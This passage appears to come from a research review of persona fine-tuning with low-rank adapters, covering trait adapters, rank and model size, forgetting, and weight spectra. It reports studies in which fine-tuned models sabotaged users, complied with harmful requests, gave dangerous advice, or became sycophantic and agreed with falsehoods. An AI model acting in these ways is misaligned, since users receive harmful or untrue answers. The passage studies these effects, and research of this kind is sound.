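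All ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B changed both its answers to a personality questionnaire and a judge's ratings of its ordinary replies. Each adapter changed its target trait most but also changed others. On the other five models, the researchers mostly ran only the questionnaire and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evidence across model sizes is therefore largely about self-reported traits, which Han and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behavior.

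The researchers could also adjust and combine the adapters after training. If $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$ are the changes that two adapters make to a weight matrix, the combined matrix is

$$W = W_0 + s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2.$$

Setting $s_1 = 2$ doubles the first change, and $s_1 = -1$ reverses it. Reversing the adapter that raises neuroticism had much the same effect as using the one that lowers it. When the researchers gave the model the sum of an adapter for low conscientiousness and one for high extraversion, its replies showed about as little conscientiousness as with the first adapter alone and almost as much extraversion as with the second alone.

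The reversals suggest that each adapter learned something closer to a scale with two ends, since reversing the change in a model that had only memorised a cheerful person's phrases would not obviously make it gloomy. That scale could still be one of style, because formal wording and slang are also opposites.

Turning an adapter up too far damages a model's general abilities, but on MMLU the damage was much smaller in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, using five adapters together usually did little harm up to a combined strength of about two adapters at normal strength. Even when a small model learns a trait readily, its size may therefore limit how strongly a developer can impose that trait.

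### Agreeableness and harmful requests

One of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to testing values. With the adapter that lowers agreeableness, the model complied with more harmful requests. The researchers' definition of agreeableness includes altruism as well as trust and compliance, so the adapter may have weakened a concern for others that leads to refusals, even though a disagreeable person might be expected to refuse more often. On this reading, a low-rank adapter for a personality trait also changed a decision about harm that follows from the trait.

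Another, more superficial explanation is that refusals often begin with "I'm sorry", an agreeable phrase that training against polite replies could make less likely. A model that doesn't begin with an apology may go on to answer the request. As this explanation would predict, raising agreeableness reduced compliance with jailbreaks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Someone who cared more about others would have little reason to refuse those.

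Adding an adapter for high conscientiousness kept much of the protection against jailbreaks and caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. This result is harder to explain by apologies alone. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by starting every reply with the same neutral words and checking whether the adapters still changed what the model agreed to do.

The control adapter complicates all of these comparisons because it changed the model's behaviour even though its trait list specified no variation on any of the five traits. The effect was clearest in a test where a user wrongly objects to an answer. The control changed the rate of mistaken apologies almost as much as the adapter that raises agreeableness did. Something else in the training process, such as the teacher's manner or the self-reflection stage, must have had an effect. A study that compares adapter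 ranks or model sizes needs a control for each combination of rank and size, because this side effect may also depend on them.

### Compressing an adapter and training a small one

The researchers trained their adapters at rank 64 and then looked at what happened when they reduced the rank. The changes in traits, and the models' performance, remained strong down to rank 1. To see what such a reduction involves, write the adapter's change to a matrix as a sum of 64 parts in order of size:

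$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{64} \ge 0.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction the adapter can add to the matrix's output, $v_i$ determines which inputs activate it, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The standard way to reduce the rank to 1 is to keep only $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. If the model still shows the trait, the other 63 terms were not essential to it.

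This result shows that a rank-1 adapter can express a trait once training at rank 64 has found the right direction. Training at rank 1 from the start might be slower or settle on a worse direction, and the researchers leave open whether it would work. A rank-1 adapter has one output direction for each matrix it modifies, and a model has hundreds of matrices, so the trait need not lie along a single direction in the model as a whole.

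Mukherjee and colleagues trained models directly at different ranks, using bad advice as the data. For Qwen 2.5 14B, they fitted lines relating the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic to the rate on new topics. Across five new topics, the slopes for low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. For example, if the slopes were 0.60 and 0.47 and both intercepts were −0.5 on a probit scale, a model that gave unsafe answers to 90% of questions on the training topic would give them to 61% or 54% of questions on the new topic. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, so the location of the change mattered more than its rank.

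The slope doesn't measure how easily each adapter learned the persona. A low-rank adapter might need more training to reach 90%, but at that point it would apply the persona to new topics about as well as full fine-tuning. These rank comparisons come from a 14B model, and no similar comparisons exist for a small one.

### Harmful advice as an easy case

Vetter and colleagues note that emergent misalignment also appears with rank-1 adapters and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. This counts against the claim that small models and low-rank adapters can learn only surface features.

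But harmful advice may be unusually easy to learn, because every example pushes the model towards the worse answer and pretraining data already includes characters who give such advice. An adapter that only has to weaken the assistant's caution could succeed at a rank too low to teach a more complicated set of judgements.

A very small model can also give dangerous advice because it lacks knowledge. If fine-tuning damages what it knows, a judge may mistake its errors for recklessness. A control trained on sound advice, like the one Vetter and colleagues used with larger models, is therefore even more important below a billion parameters, where ordinary mistakes are more common.

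### A claimed threshold at rank 16

*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (Malíčková, 2026) reports a threshold at rank 16 for transferring a persona between languages, unlike studies that find rank makes little difference. Malíčková trained models on up to 1,458 conversation pairs in seven languages to respond like a coach who asks probing questions instead of offering solutions. According to her, lower-rank adapters could not carry the persona across languages, and higher-rank adapters overfitted, learning quirks of the examples that did not help with new text.

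Her comparison of ranks 8, 16 and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B measures loss and perplexity, not how well the model learned the persona. With all the data, rank 32 had an evaluation loss of 0.938. The lowest validation loss in the paper's abstract is 0.919, so rank 16 probably beat rank 32 by no more than about 0.02. Even with so similar a loss, the two adapters could differ greatly in judgement or not at all.

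The settings could also have produced the pattern. Thinking Machines explain that an adapter's first update is a sum of $r$ parts, each of which has the same expected value $\Delta$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\Delta_i \approx \alpha\,\Delta.$$

If $\alpha$ is fixed, the first update is about equally large at every rank. Malíčková set $\alpha$ to twice the rank and kept the same peak learning rate, so the first update at rank 32 was about four times as large as at rank 8. Rank 8 may therefore have trained too slowly and rank 32 too fast, with rank 16 in between, even if rank itself made no difference. She also trained at all three ranks for five epochs (passes through the data), although she found elsewhere in the paper that models began to overfit after three.

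The threshold can disappear when researchers keep $\alpha$ fixed. *MarineSparkLM-4B* (2026) describes a 4B model trained to answer questions about marine engineering. With $\alpha$ at 32, the model's best validation losses were 1.853 at rank 8, 1.853 at rank 16 and 1.850 at rank 64. The data had no persona, but the result shows that an eightfold increase in rank may make no practical difference to the loss, even in a small model.

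The rank with the lowest loss may not produce the best text. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, tested several ranks on GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, by having it turn data into short descriptions. Rank 16 gave the lowest validation loss, but rank 4 gave the best score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text.

Malíčková also measures behaviour separately, as the share of replies that end with a question mark across 18 conversational scenarios in each of the seven languages. This captures part of what a Socratic coach does, but a model that ended its usual advice with "Does that help?" would get a perfect score. Her results are therefore weak evidence about how much rank a persona needs, and even weaker evidence about values.

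### Why reasoning may need more than a persona does

The evidence for high ranks is stronger in mathematics. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using one graphics processor for less than a day. Adapters of rank 8 consistently failed, while rank 256 worked in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Their best model solved 40.0% of the 30 competition problems in AIME 24, a gain of 11.1 percentage points, or about three problems, over its score before training. Models already specialised in mathematics got much worse.

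This seems to contradict Thinking Machines' finding that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. But Thinking Machines used models with 8 billion parameters and searched for the best learning rates. A lack of storage can't easily explain the failure at rank 8, because a rank-8 adapter on a model with half the width and half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 6 million parameters, while each attempt at a problem supplies only about one bit of information. The adapter may instead have improved too slowly for the small training budget, or the small model may have produced too few correct solutions for the training to reward.

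*On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026), by Mind Lab, offers some support for the second explanation. It argues that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things a model can already do some of the time, so a small adapter has more abilities to strengthen in a more capable model. In the table, a gain of 20% means that training closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

| Model and training | Trained parameters | Gain on AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Gain on GPQA Diamond (science) |
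|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, all weights | 1.5 billion | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 7B, rank 64 | 0.16 billion | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| 32B, rank 8 | 0.07 billion | 20.6% | 33.0% |

The largest model had the smallest adapter and improved the most. As *On the Scaling of PEFT* acknowledges, model size and training method change together in this comparison, so their effects can't be separated. A fair comparison would also train the 1.5B model with small adapters.

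Persona training differs from this in two ways. First, SFT and DPO supply the character's replies, so the model doesn't have to find a good answer by chance to learn from. Second, many traits require roughly the same change on every prompt. Adding the same direction to a model's activations can make its replies more relaxed whether the question is about steroids or a broken bicycle. Hard problems each require different steps, and one direction per matrix may not be enough to produce them.

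However, some characters are more like mathematics because they require judgement case by case. The risk-averse agent that Dhoot and colleagues trained has to accept good gambles and decline poor ones, so making it more cautious about every gamble would not be enough. Rank-1 adapters worked for the Big Five, but that doesn't show that rank 1 would be enough for judgements like these.

A small model may also learn what the character cares about but fail to apply it. If a 1B model trained to be risk-averse picks the wrong gamble, it may have made an arithmetic error rather than failed to learn caution. Asking it separately which option is riskier would help to distinguish the two.

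### Evidence from models below 4 billion parameters

There is hardly any evidence on values in models below 4 billion parameters. Marquardt and Brule trained a 1B model that learned a conversational tone, but they did not test its values. Bhatia and colleagues shifted the opinions of a 3B model by training all its weights, without a persona. Rajput and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, with little success.

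The best comparison that includes such small models comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on data shaped by beliefs about oneself. It drew on Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. Each model had six adapters, one for each belief that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and one for each opposite. The training data for each adapter were immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that came from its belief. At most 1.2% of the replies contained words that name a belief.

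The test described 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. They were most interested in questions the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes or explains what happened. They expected no consistent shift on these questions if a model had learned only the wording of the reactions. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often the models chose the trained belief, from a baseline of 16.7%.

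| Family | Small model | 8B model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16.9 (3B) | 23.3 | 23.9 (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 14.4 (1.7B) | 19.4 | 19.4 (14B) |

Even the 1.7B model shifted about three quarters as much as the larger models in its family. In both families, the shift grew between the small model and the 8B one, then barely changed in models above 8 billion parameters. The difference between small and large models is uncertain. Allowing for variation between adapters as well as questions, the 95% interval for the 1.7B model runs from 6.7 to 24.6 points, which includes the estimates for all the larger models.

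Wu and colleagues also report the ratio between the shift on these untrained kinds of question and the shift on the trained kind. For the 3B Llama model the ratio was 0.72, which implies a shift of about 23.5 points on the trained kind. This is roughly the same as for the 8B and 70B models, so the 3B model learned the reactions about as well but applied the belief less widely. The 1.7B Qwen model learned the reactions less well, but its ratio was 0.95, so nearly all of the shift extended to the untrained kinds of question. Each small model was trained with only one seed, so these differences may not replicate. If they do, small models can fall short either by learning less or by generalising less.

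The form of the data mattered as much as model size. When Wu and colleagues presented sentences to Llama 3.1 8B as the model's own replies, the shift was 22.0 points, but it was only 11.2 when they presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. That gap is larger than the one between the 70B and 1.7B models. A developer with a small model might gain more from rewriting the training data as the assistant's own replies than from moving to a larger model.

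Training control adapters on emotionally neutral replies made three of the models choose "worthy" 13.9 to 24.4 points more often. Adapters trained on that belief raised the rate by another 5.0 to 16.7 points. If they had been compared only with the untrained model, the whole increase would have seemed to come from training on the belief.

These beliefs can affect conduct. Models trained on reactions that reflect a belief in being incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly. But the comparison across all ten model sizes used the questionnaire, in which the model never writes a reply. Believing oneself incapable is also not a moral value, since a person can believe it and still be honest, loyal or generous.

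Evidence about what small models write is weaker. *PsychAdapter* (2024) made Gemma 2B produce text that reflects chosen personality scores by adding 55,296 parameters, about 0.003% of the model. The method, which is not LoRA, learned from social media and blog posts whose personality scores came from an analysis of their language. The paper shows that a small model can write like a certain type of person with very few added parameters, but it doesn't test whether the model would also make decisions like that type of person.

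*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, a set of unreviewed working notes, describes training a rank-16 adapter for each of 100 personality adjectives, with 214 preference pairs per adjective. A judge compared replies from the adapted and original models without knowing which was which, and picked the adapted model's reply 67% of the time on average (chance is 50%). The experimenters concluded that the adapters are "weak persona directions that become personas when amplified".

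This result could mean that 3 billion parameters or rank 16 is too little, but other causes are at least as likely. According to the notes, the learning rate was about ten times the recommended one, and 214 pairs is a small dataset. Some traits are also harder to show in one reply than others. Conscientiousness scored lowest, at 54%, partly because a single message can't show whether someone is punctual. The notes include no comparable behaviour test of a larger model or a different rank.

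No experiment here gives a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters a character with unusual values and then tests the character's decisions on new topics. The results from emergent misalignment and from Beck's beliefs make it unlikely that such models can learn only phrases, but they don't show that a small model could learn a particular person's values.

### Crossing rank, size and type of data

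To find out whether rank or model size sets the limit, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could use three models from one family, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and train each at ranks 1, 16 and 64 and with full fine-tuning. The character could again be the sailor who puts loyalty to friends above rules. One dataset would have his voice without his judgements, another would have his judgements in the assistant's ordinary voice, and a third would have both. With four seeds, the experiment would need 144 training runs (3 models × 4 training methods × 3 datasets × 4 seeds), plus control runs on ordinary answers.

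The test would be the expenses system in which the model can only approve or flag a claim. The score is how much more often it approves a friend's claim than a stranger's. Subtracting the score of the voice-only adapter from that of the adapter trained on both voice and judgements gives the effect of adding the judgements to the training data. These invented results show why rank and size need to vary together:

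| Rank | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 30 points |
| 64 | 25 points | 32 points |

The 1B model learns most of the judgement but needs a larger adapter than the 8B model. Raising the rank increases the effect from 5 to 25 points in the 1B model, but only from 30 to 32 in the 8B model. The interaction, which is the difference between these two increases, is $(25 - 5) - (32 - 30) = 18$ points. Testing rank only on the 8B model would suggest that it hardly matters, and testing size only at rank 1 would suggest that a 1B model can't learn the judgement. The interaction might arise if the larger model already had a direction for loyalty that the adapter could strengthen, while the smaller one had to learn it from several weaker directions.

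The researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each rank and model, and keep $\alpha$ fixed, to avoid mistaking slow training for a low limit. They should also ask each model which claims come from friends. If the 1B model could answer correctly but still treated friends and strangers alike at every rank, even with full fine-tuning, adapter size could not be the reason. If it learned to favour friends from judgements written in an ordinary voice, but not from the dataset that combines the judgements with the sailor's voice, the voice would be interfering with learning the judgements. A developer could then train the judgements first and add the voice afterwards.

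## What fine-tuning forgets and how it alters the weights

Developers often choose adapters because they disturb the original model less than full fine-tuning does. There is fairly good evidence that models trained with adapters forget less, but nearly all of it concerns knowledge and skills, so it leaves open whether the assistant's old values also survive persona training, with the persona changing only how the model speaks.

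### Forgetting after training on code and mathematics

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. The researchers trained on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of plain text or a smaller set of instructions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests from other fields: HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

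| Training data | Average on the three tests, adapter | Average, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 61.7% (rank 256) | 54.5% |
| Code, instructions | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, plain text | 61.6% (rank 256) | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 56.7% (rank 256) | 55.9% |

The adapters forgot much less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any less after training on mathematics. At the usual ranks, they also learned less. After four passes through the coding instructions, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of a set of programming problems and the rank-64 adapter 41.7%, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. The rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less, so weaker learning may explain some of the difference in forgetting, but not all of it. Similarly, if an adapter trained on a persona leaves the assistant's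 values in place, it may simply have failed to learn the character.

A bigger problem with applying the result to values is that forgetting in these experiments was a side effect, since nothing in a Python tutorial contradicts school science. But if a character in the persona data lies to customers when the assistant would have told them the truth, the training data directly contradicts the assistant's old judgement. Training an adapter on that data could replace the judgement without causing any other forgetting. The result is more relevant to data that contains only a voice, where any change in values would also be a side effect.

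Later work makes the advantage of adapters look less dependable. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that an ordinary adapter's performance outside the training task "drops substantially". It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the model's earlier abilities, which reduces the drop by roughly four percentage points. The method uses sample data to estimate which weights matter, and broader samples protect more. To protect values this way, a developer would presumably have to include examples of value-laden decisions in the sample, since science questions would identify the weights that matter for science. *Least but not Last* (2026) looks for a better balance between learning and forgetting by choosing which components of the original weight matrices to train.

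Two papers study refusals, which come closer to values. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) tests whether models still refuse requests and avoid toxic text after fine-tuning, and proposes a way to preserve this behaviour. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) instead teaches models to refuse harmful requests without losing other abilities. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that full fine-tuning can learn the new task perfectly while its error on the old one stays above a fixed level. An adapter can avoid this if the new task requires changes in only a few directions. In an experiment with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, however, the adapter no longer offered a good compromise between safety and usefulness. The model's small size may not be the cause, because it also wasn't a reasoning model.

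### Singular values and stable rank

Benchmarks measure forgetting from the outside. Researchers can also compare the weight matrices before and after training. The strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the parts $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ that make up a matrix are its singular values, and the list of them is its spectrum. The rank counts how many are above zero, however tiny they are. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

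$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The numerator also equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, which makes small cases easy to work out. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the vector $(1, 1)$ to three times its length and leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The squares of its entries add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and dividing by the square of the largest singular value gives a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. The ordinary rank is 2, but the stable rank is close to 1 because the larger singular value contributes 9 of the 10. If both singular values were 3, the stable rank would be 2.

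In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (2025), Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping applied this measure to adapters with ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on three language-understanding tasks. The stable rank of the adapter's change grew much more slowly than the rank they set and stayed within a narrow range. If persona adapters behave the same way, raising the rank from 16 to 64 may hardly make the change more varied. That would also help explain why the trait adapters in *Persona Cartography* still worked after compression to rank 1.

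When Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on plain code, capturing 90% of the variation in the weight change took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They point out that a low-rank solution could still exist, since full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the rank of the change.

Awofeso and colleagues also measured the stable rank of the whole matrix after training. Accuracy was good while the stable rank stayed close to its original value and declined once it passed a threshold that depended on the task and the model. They suggest that adapters work well because their changes stay small and aligned with the structure of the original weights. But the stable rank depends only on the sizes of the singular values, so checking whether the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ are aligned with the original ones requires a separate measurement.

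### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, did check the directions. They took each of the strongest singular vectors $y$ of a fine-tuned matrix and computed its cosine similarity with every singular vector $x_i$ of the original. A cosine near 1 means that two directions are nearly the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. They call $y$ an intruder dimension if

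$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

for some chosen threshold $\varepsilon$.

An intruder dimension is a new mixture of the original directions that has become one of the matrix's strongest. It can be unlike every original direction, even though together they span the whole space, because the space has so many dimensions. In two dimensions, every vector is within 45 degrees of one of the two axes or its reverse. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016, with each of them.

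Adapters trained on Llama 2 7B had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions. At rank 2,048, an adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the number of intruders with how much the model had forgotten. The correlation was 0.97 in a small RoBERTa model trained at several learning rates, where they measured forgetting by how much worse the model got at predicting text like its pretraining data. It was 0.59 in Llama 2 7B, where they measured forgetting on the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

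To test for a causal link, they left each adapter in place but weakened the strongest intruder in every matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change from fine-tuning, and $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ is the intruder's part of the fine-tuned matrix. $\lambda = 1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. For Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders interfere with what the model learned in pretraining.

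Adapters also lost their usual advantage under some settings. With a high learning rate, they had many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Adapters with the scaling constant $\alpha$ fixed at 8 reached the same accuracy as those with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, but forgot more. A study that fixes $\alpha$ to make learning easier to compare across ranks should therefore measure forgetting as well.

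Training in stages had the largest effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, most of all at low ranks. Character training also has stages, and a developer might teach a persona's judgements first and its voice afterwards. These results suggest that training the voice could weaken the judgements, so it would be worth testing the judgements again at the end.

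### Why a spectrum cannot identify a value

None of these quantities depends on how a direction affects the model's behavior, so they can't show whether an adapter will raise or lower a trait. Reversing an adapter leaves the singular values and stable rank of its weight change the same, but in *Persona Cartography* it turned an adapter that raises neuroticism into one that lowers it.

The spectrum of a weight change can show how large the change is and how many directions share it. Comparing those directions with the original ones can also suggest that other abilities have suffered. To connect these measurements with a model's values, researchers need a direction whose meaning they already know, such as a persona vector, or they must alter part of the adapter and observe the behaviour. For example, they could gradually weaken a persona adapter's intruder dimensions and score the voice and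 the decisions separately. If the old decisions returned while the voice survived, the new decisions would depend on the intruder dimensions more than the voice does. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied code, mathematics, instructions and classification, not personas, so it isn't known whether the voice or the new decisions would fade first.

### The benchmark scores of the loving and misaligned models

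Maiya and colleagues ran five benchmarks on their flourishing, loving and misaligned models and concluded that character training has "little to no effect" on general capabilities, unless the persona is meant to affect them. Three of the benchmarks make up Biderman and colleagues' measure of forgetting, so the same average can be computed for these models. The other two are MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods.

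| Model | Persona | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of the three forgetting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 67.4 | 45.9 | 64.2 |
| | Loving | 65.3 | 45.4 | 62.9 |
| | Misaligned | 53.9 | 34.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 74.1 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| | Loving | 74.4 | 47.4 | 63.3 |
| | Misaligned | 73.5 | 35.6 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 60.6 | 43.9 | 56.8 |
| | Loving | 59.2 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
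| | Misaligned | 56.8 | 35.8 | 55.0 |

The conclusion holds up well for knowledge and common sense in the loving models. Llama's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, which is less than the standard error of either score (more than 3 points). Qwen's average on the three tests rose, mostly because its WinoGrande score went from 59.5 to 70.0.

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 7.3 points under the loving persona. Each score has a standard error of 1.2, so the drop is about four times what chance would typically produce. Maiya and colleagues write that only the misaligned persona caused notable changes, which overlooks this drop. The flourishing persona, whose trait list calls for telling hard truths, lowered the same score by 6.8 points. The two personas are so different that their traits are unlikely to explain both drops. Something common to both training runs is a better explanation, and the control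 adapter in *Persona Cartography* shows that such side effects occur. Under the loving persona, the same training barely changed Llama's score and slightly raised Gemma's.

The misaligned Qwen is the most useful case for the inference about values. It averages 59.4 on the three tests used to show that adapters forget less, slightly above the original model, so by that measure it forgot nothing. Its MMLU score also barely changed. But its trait list included an instruction to sabotage the user, and its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points. The average also hides a rise of nearly eight points on WinoGrande and a fall of six on ARC-Challenge. A developer who checked only MMLU and the average would have seen no sign of a change.

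The misaligned version of Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU, which might mean that it forgot facts or that it learned to choose wrong answers, as its trait list recommends. Putting a different persona in the prompt could distinguish these explanations. If the loving prompt that made the misaligned Qwen adapter behave better also restored Llama's MMLU score, Llama must not have forgotten the facts. The interview adapters in *InterviewSim* contradicted the record more often than the untrained model did, which has the same two possible explanations.

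### Training models to sound warm

All five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and the misaligned persona's data contained bad advice. A better test of the inference would change only the tone of the training replies and then ask the model questions in conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and four larger models (Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o).

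The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style. The conversations covered facts, code, advice and creative writing in equal measure, and included refusals so that the models would not learn to stop refusing. The published rewriting prompt told GPT-4o to preserve all the facts and "transform only the style". The researchers trained the open models with rank-8 adapters and tested them after two passes through the data.

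The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate on all four tasks:

| Task | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 points higher than the originals' in a regression that controlled for differences between tasks and models. The increase was 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

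In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user who expressed no false belief or sadness asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model replied that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming. The warm model replied that there were many differing opinions, and that some people believed in the landings while others had doubts.

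### Ruling out other causes of the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. A general loss of ability is unlikely in the four larger models, whose scores on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems hardly changed. All five models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but controlling for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

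The most important control was a second set of adapters for Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, trained on the same conversations in a cold style. GPT-4o was given the same training through OpenAI's service. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself make the larger models less accurate. Asking the same three models to be warm in a system prompt also tended to increase errors, though less, and less consistently, than warm fine-tuning did.

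The evidence is weakest for Llama 8B, the only mid-sized model. It had no cold version, and it was the only model whose MMLU score fell, by 8.6 points, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge. Its adapter had a rank of only 8, whereas the loving Llama, trained at rank 64, lost about 2 points, so a low rank evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will retain its knowledge.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which disputes that warmth is to blame, controls for the effect of training on the replies themselves. It trains three 8B models on a larger set of conversations and compares the warm versions with models trained on the same replies in their original tone. The replies in such collections may be less accurate than those the model would write itself, so training on them could increase errors whatever their tone. Replies rewritten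 to be cold are an imperfect substitute for this control, because bluntness might itself make a model more accurate and hide some of the harm done by the training.

The warm data may also have changed more than the tone. The rewriting prompt asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to 6% of the 3,667 replies, or more than 200, could have been altered in meaning. If those replies softened corrections, a model could have learned to do the same directly from them.

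With those reservations, the experiment is strong evidence that training aimed at tone can change how truthfully a model answers, at least in models of 32 billion parameters and above. It counts against the view that changing how a model speaks changes nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted the effect because people who sound warm in writing often avoid contradicting others. Their reasoning is close to the third view, in which a model that learns one trait also picks up others that accompany it in pretraining text.

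### A retention score for decisions

Whether a model keeps its skills after fine-tuning is poor evidence of whether it keeps its values. The misaligned Qwen kept its general knowledge but began to engage in sabotage, and the larger warm models kept their knowledge and refusals but became more likely to agree with falsehoods. Conversely, a model that has forgotten some chemistry may be as honest as before.

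What would show retention is a comparison of the same decisions before and after fine-tuning. Researchers would collect situations on subjects absent from the persona data, keep those in which the original model nearly always decides the same way, and, as in the expenses test, let the model respond only by choosing an action. For $n$ such situations,

$$R = \frac{\text{number of decisions that stay the same}}{n}.$$

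In an invented example, the original model repeats 96% of its earlier decisions when rerun, a control adapter trained on ordinary replies matches 91% of them, and the persona adapter matches 72%. Fine-tuning in general would then account for 5 points of the loss and the persona for another 19, regardless of any change in MMLU score. A factual question about each situation, such as whether the customer knows about the product's fault, would test whether the model could still interpret the situation correctly. A first attempt could use the released adapters from *Open Character Training* on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only the control would need training.

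A low score would not show whether the old values were gone or only overridden. Researchers could test this by briefly retraining the model on a few of the original decisions and checking whether the others came back. The misaligned GPT-4o recovered after similar brief retraining, which suggests much of the original assistant was still there.
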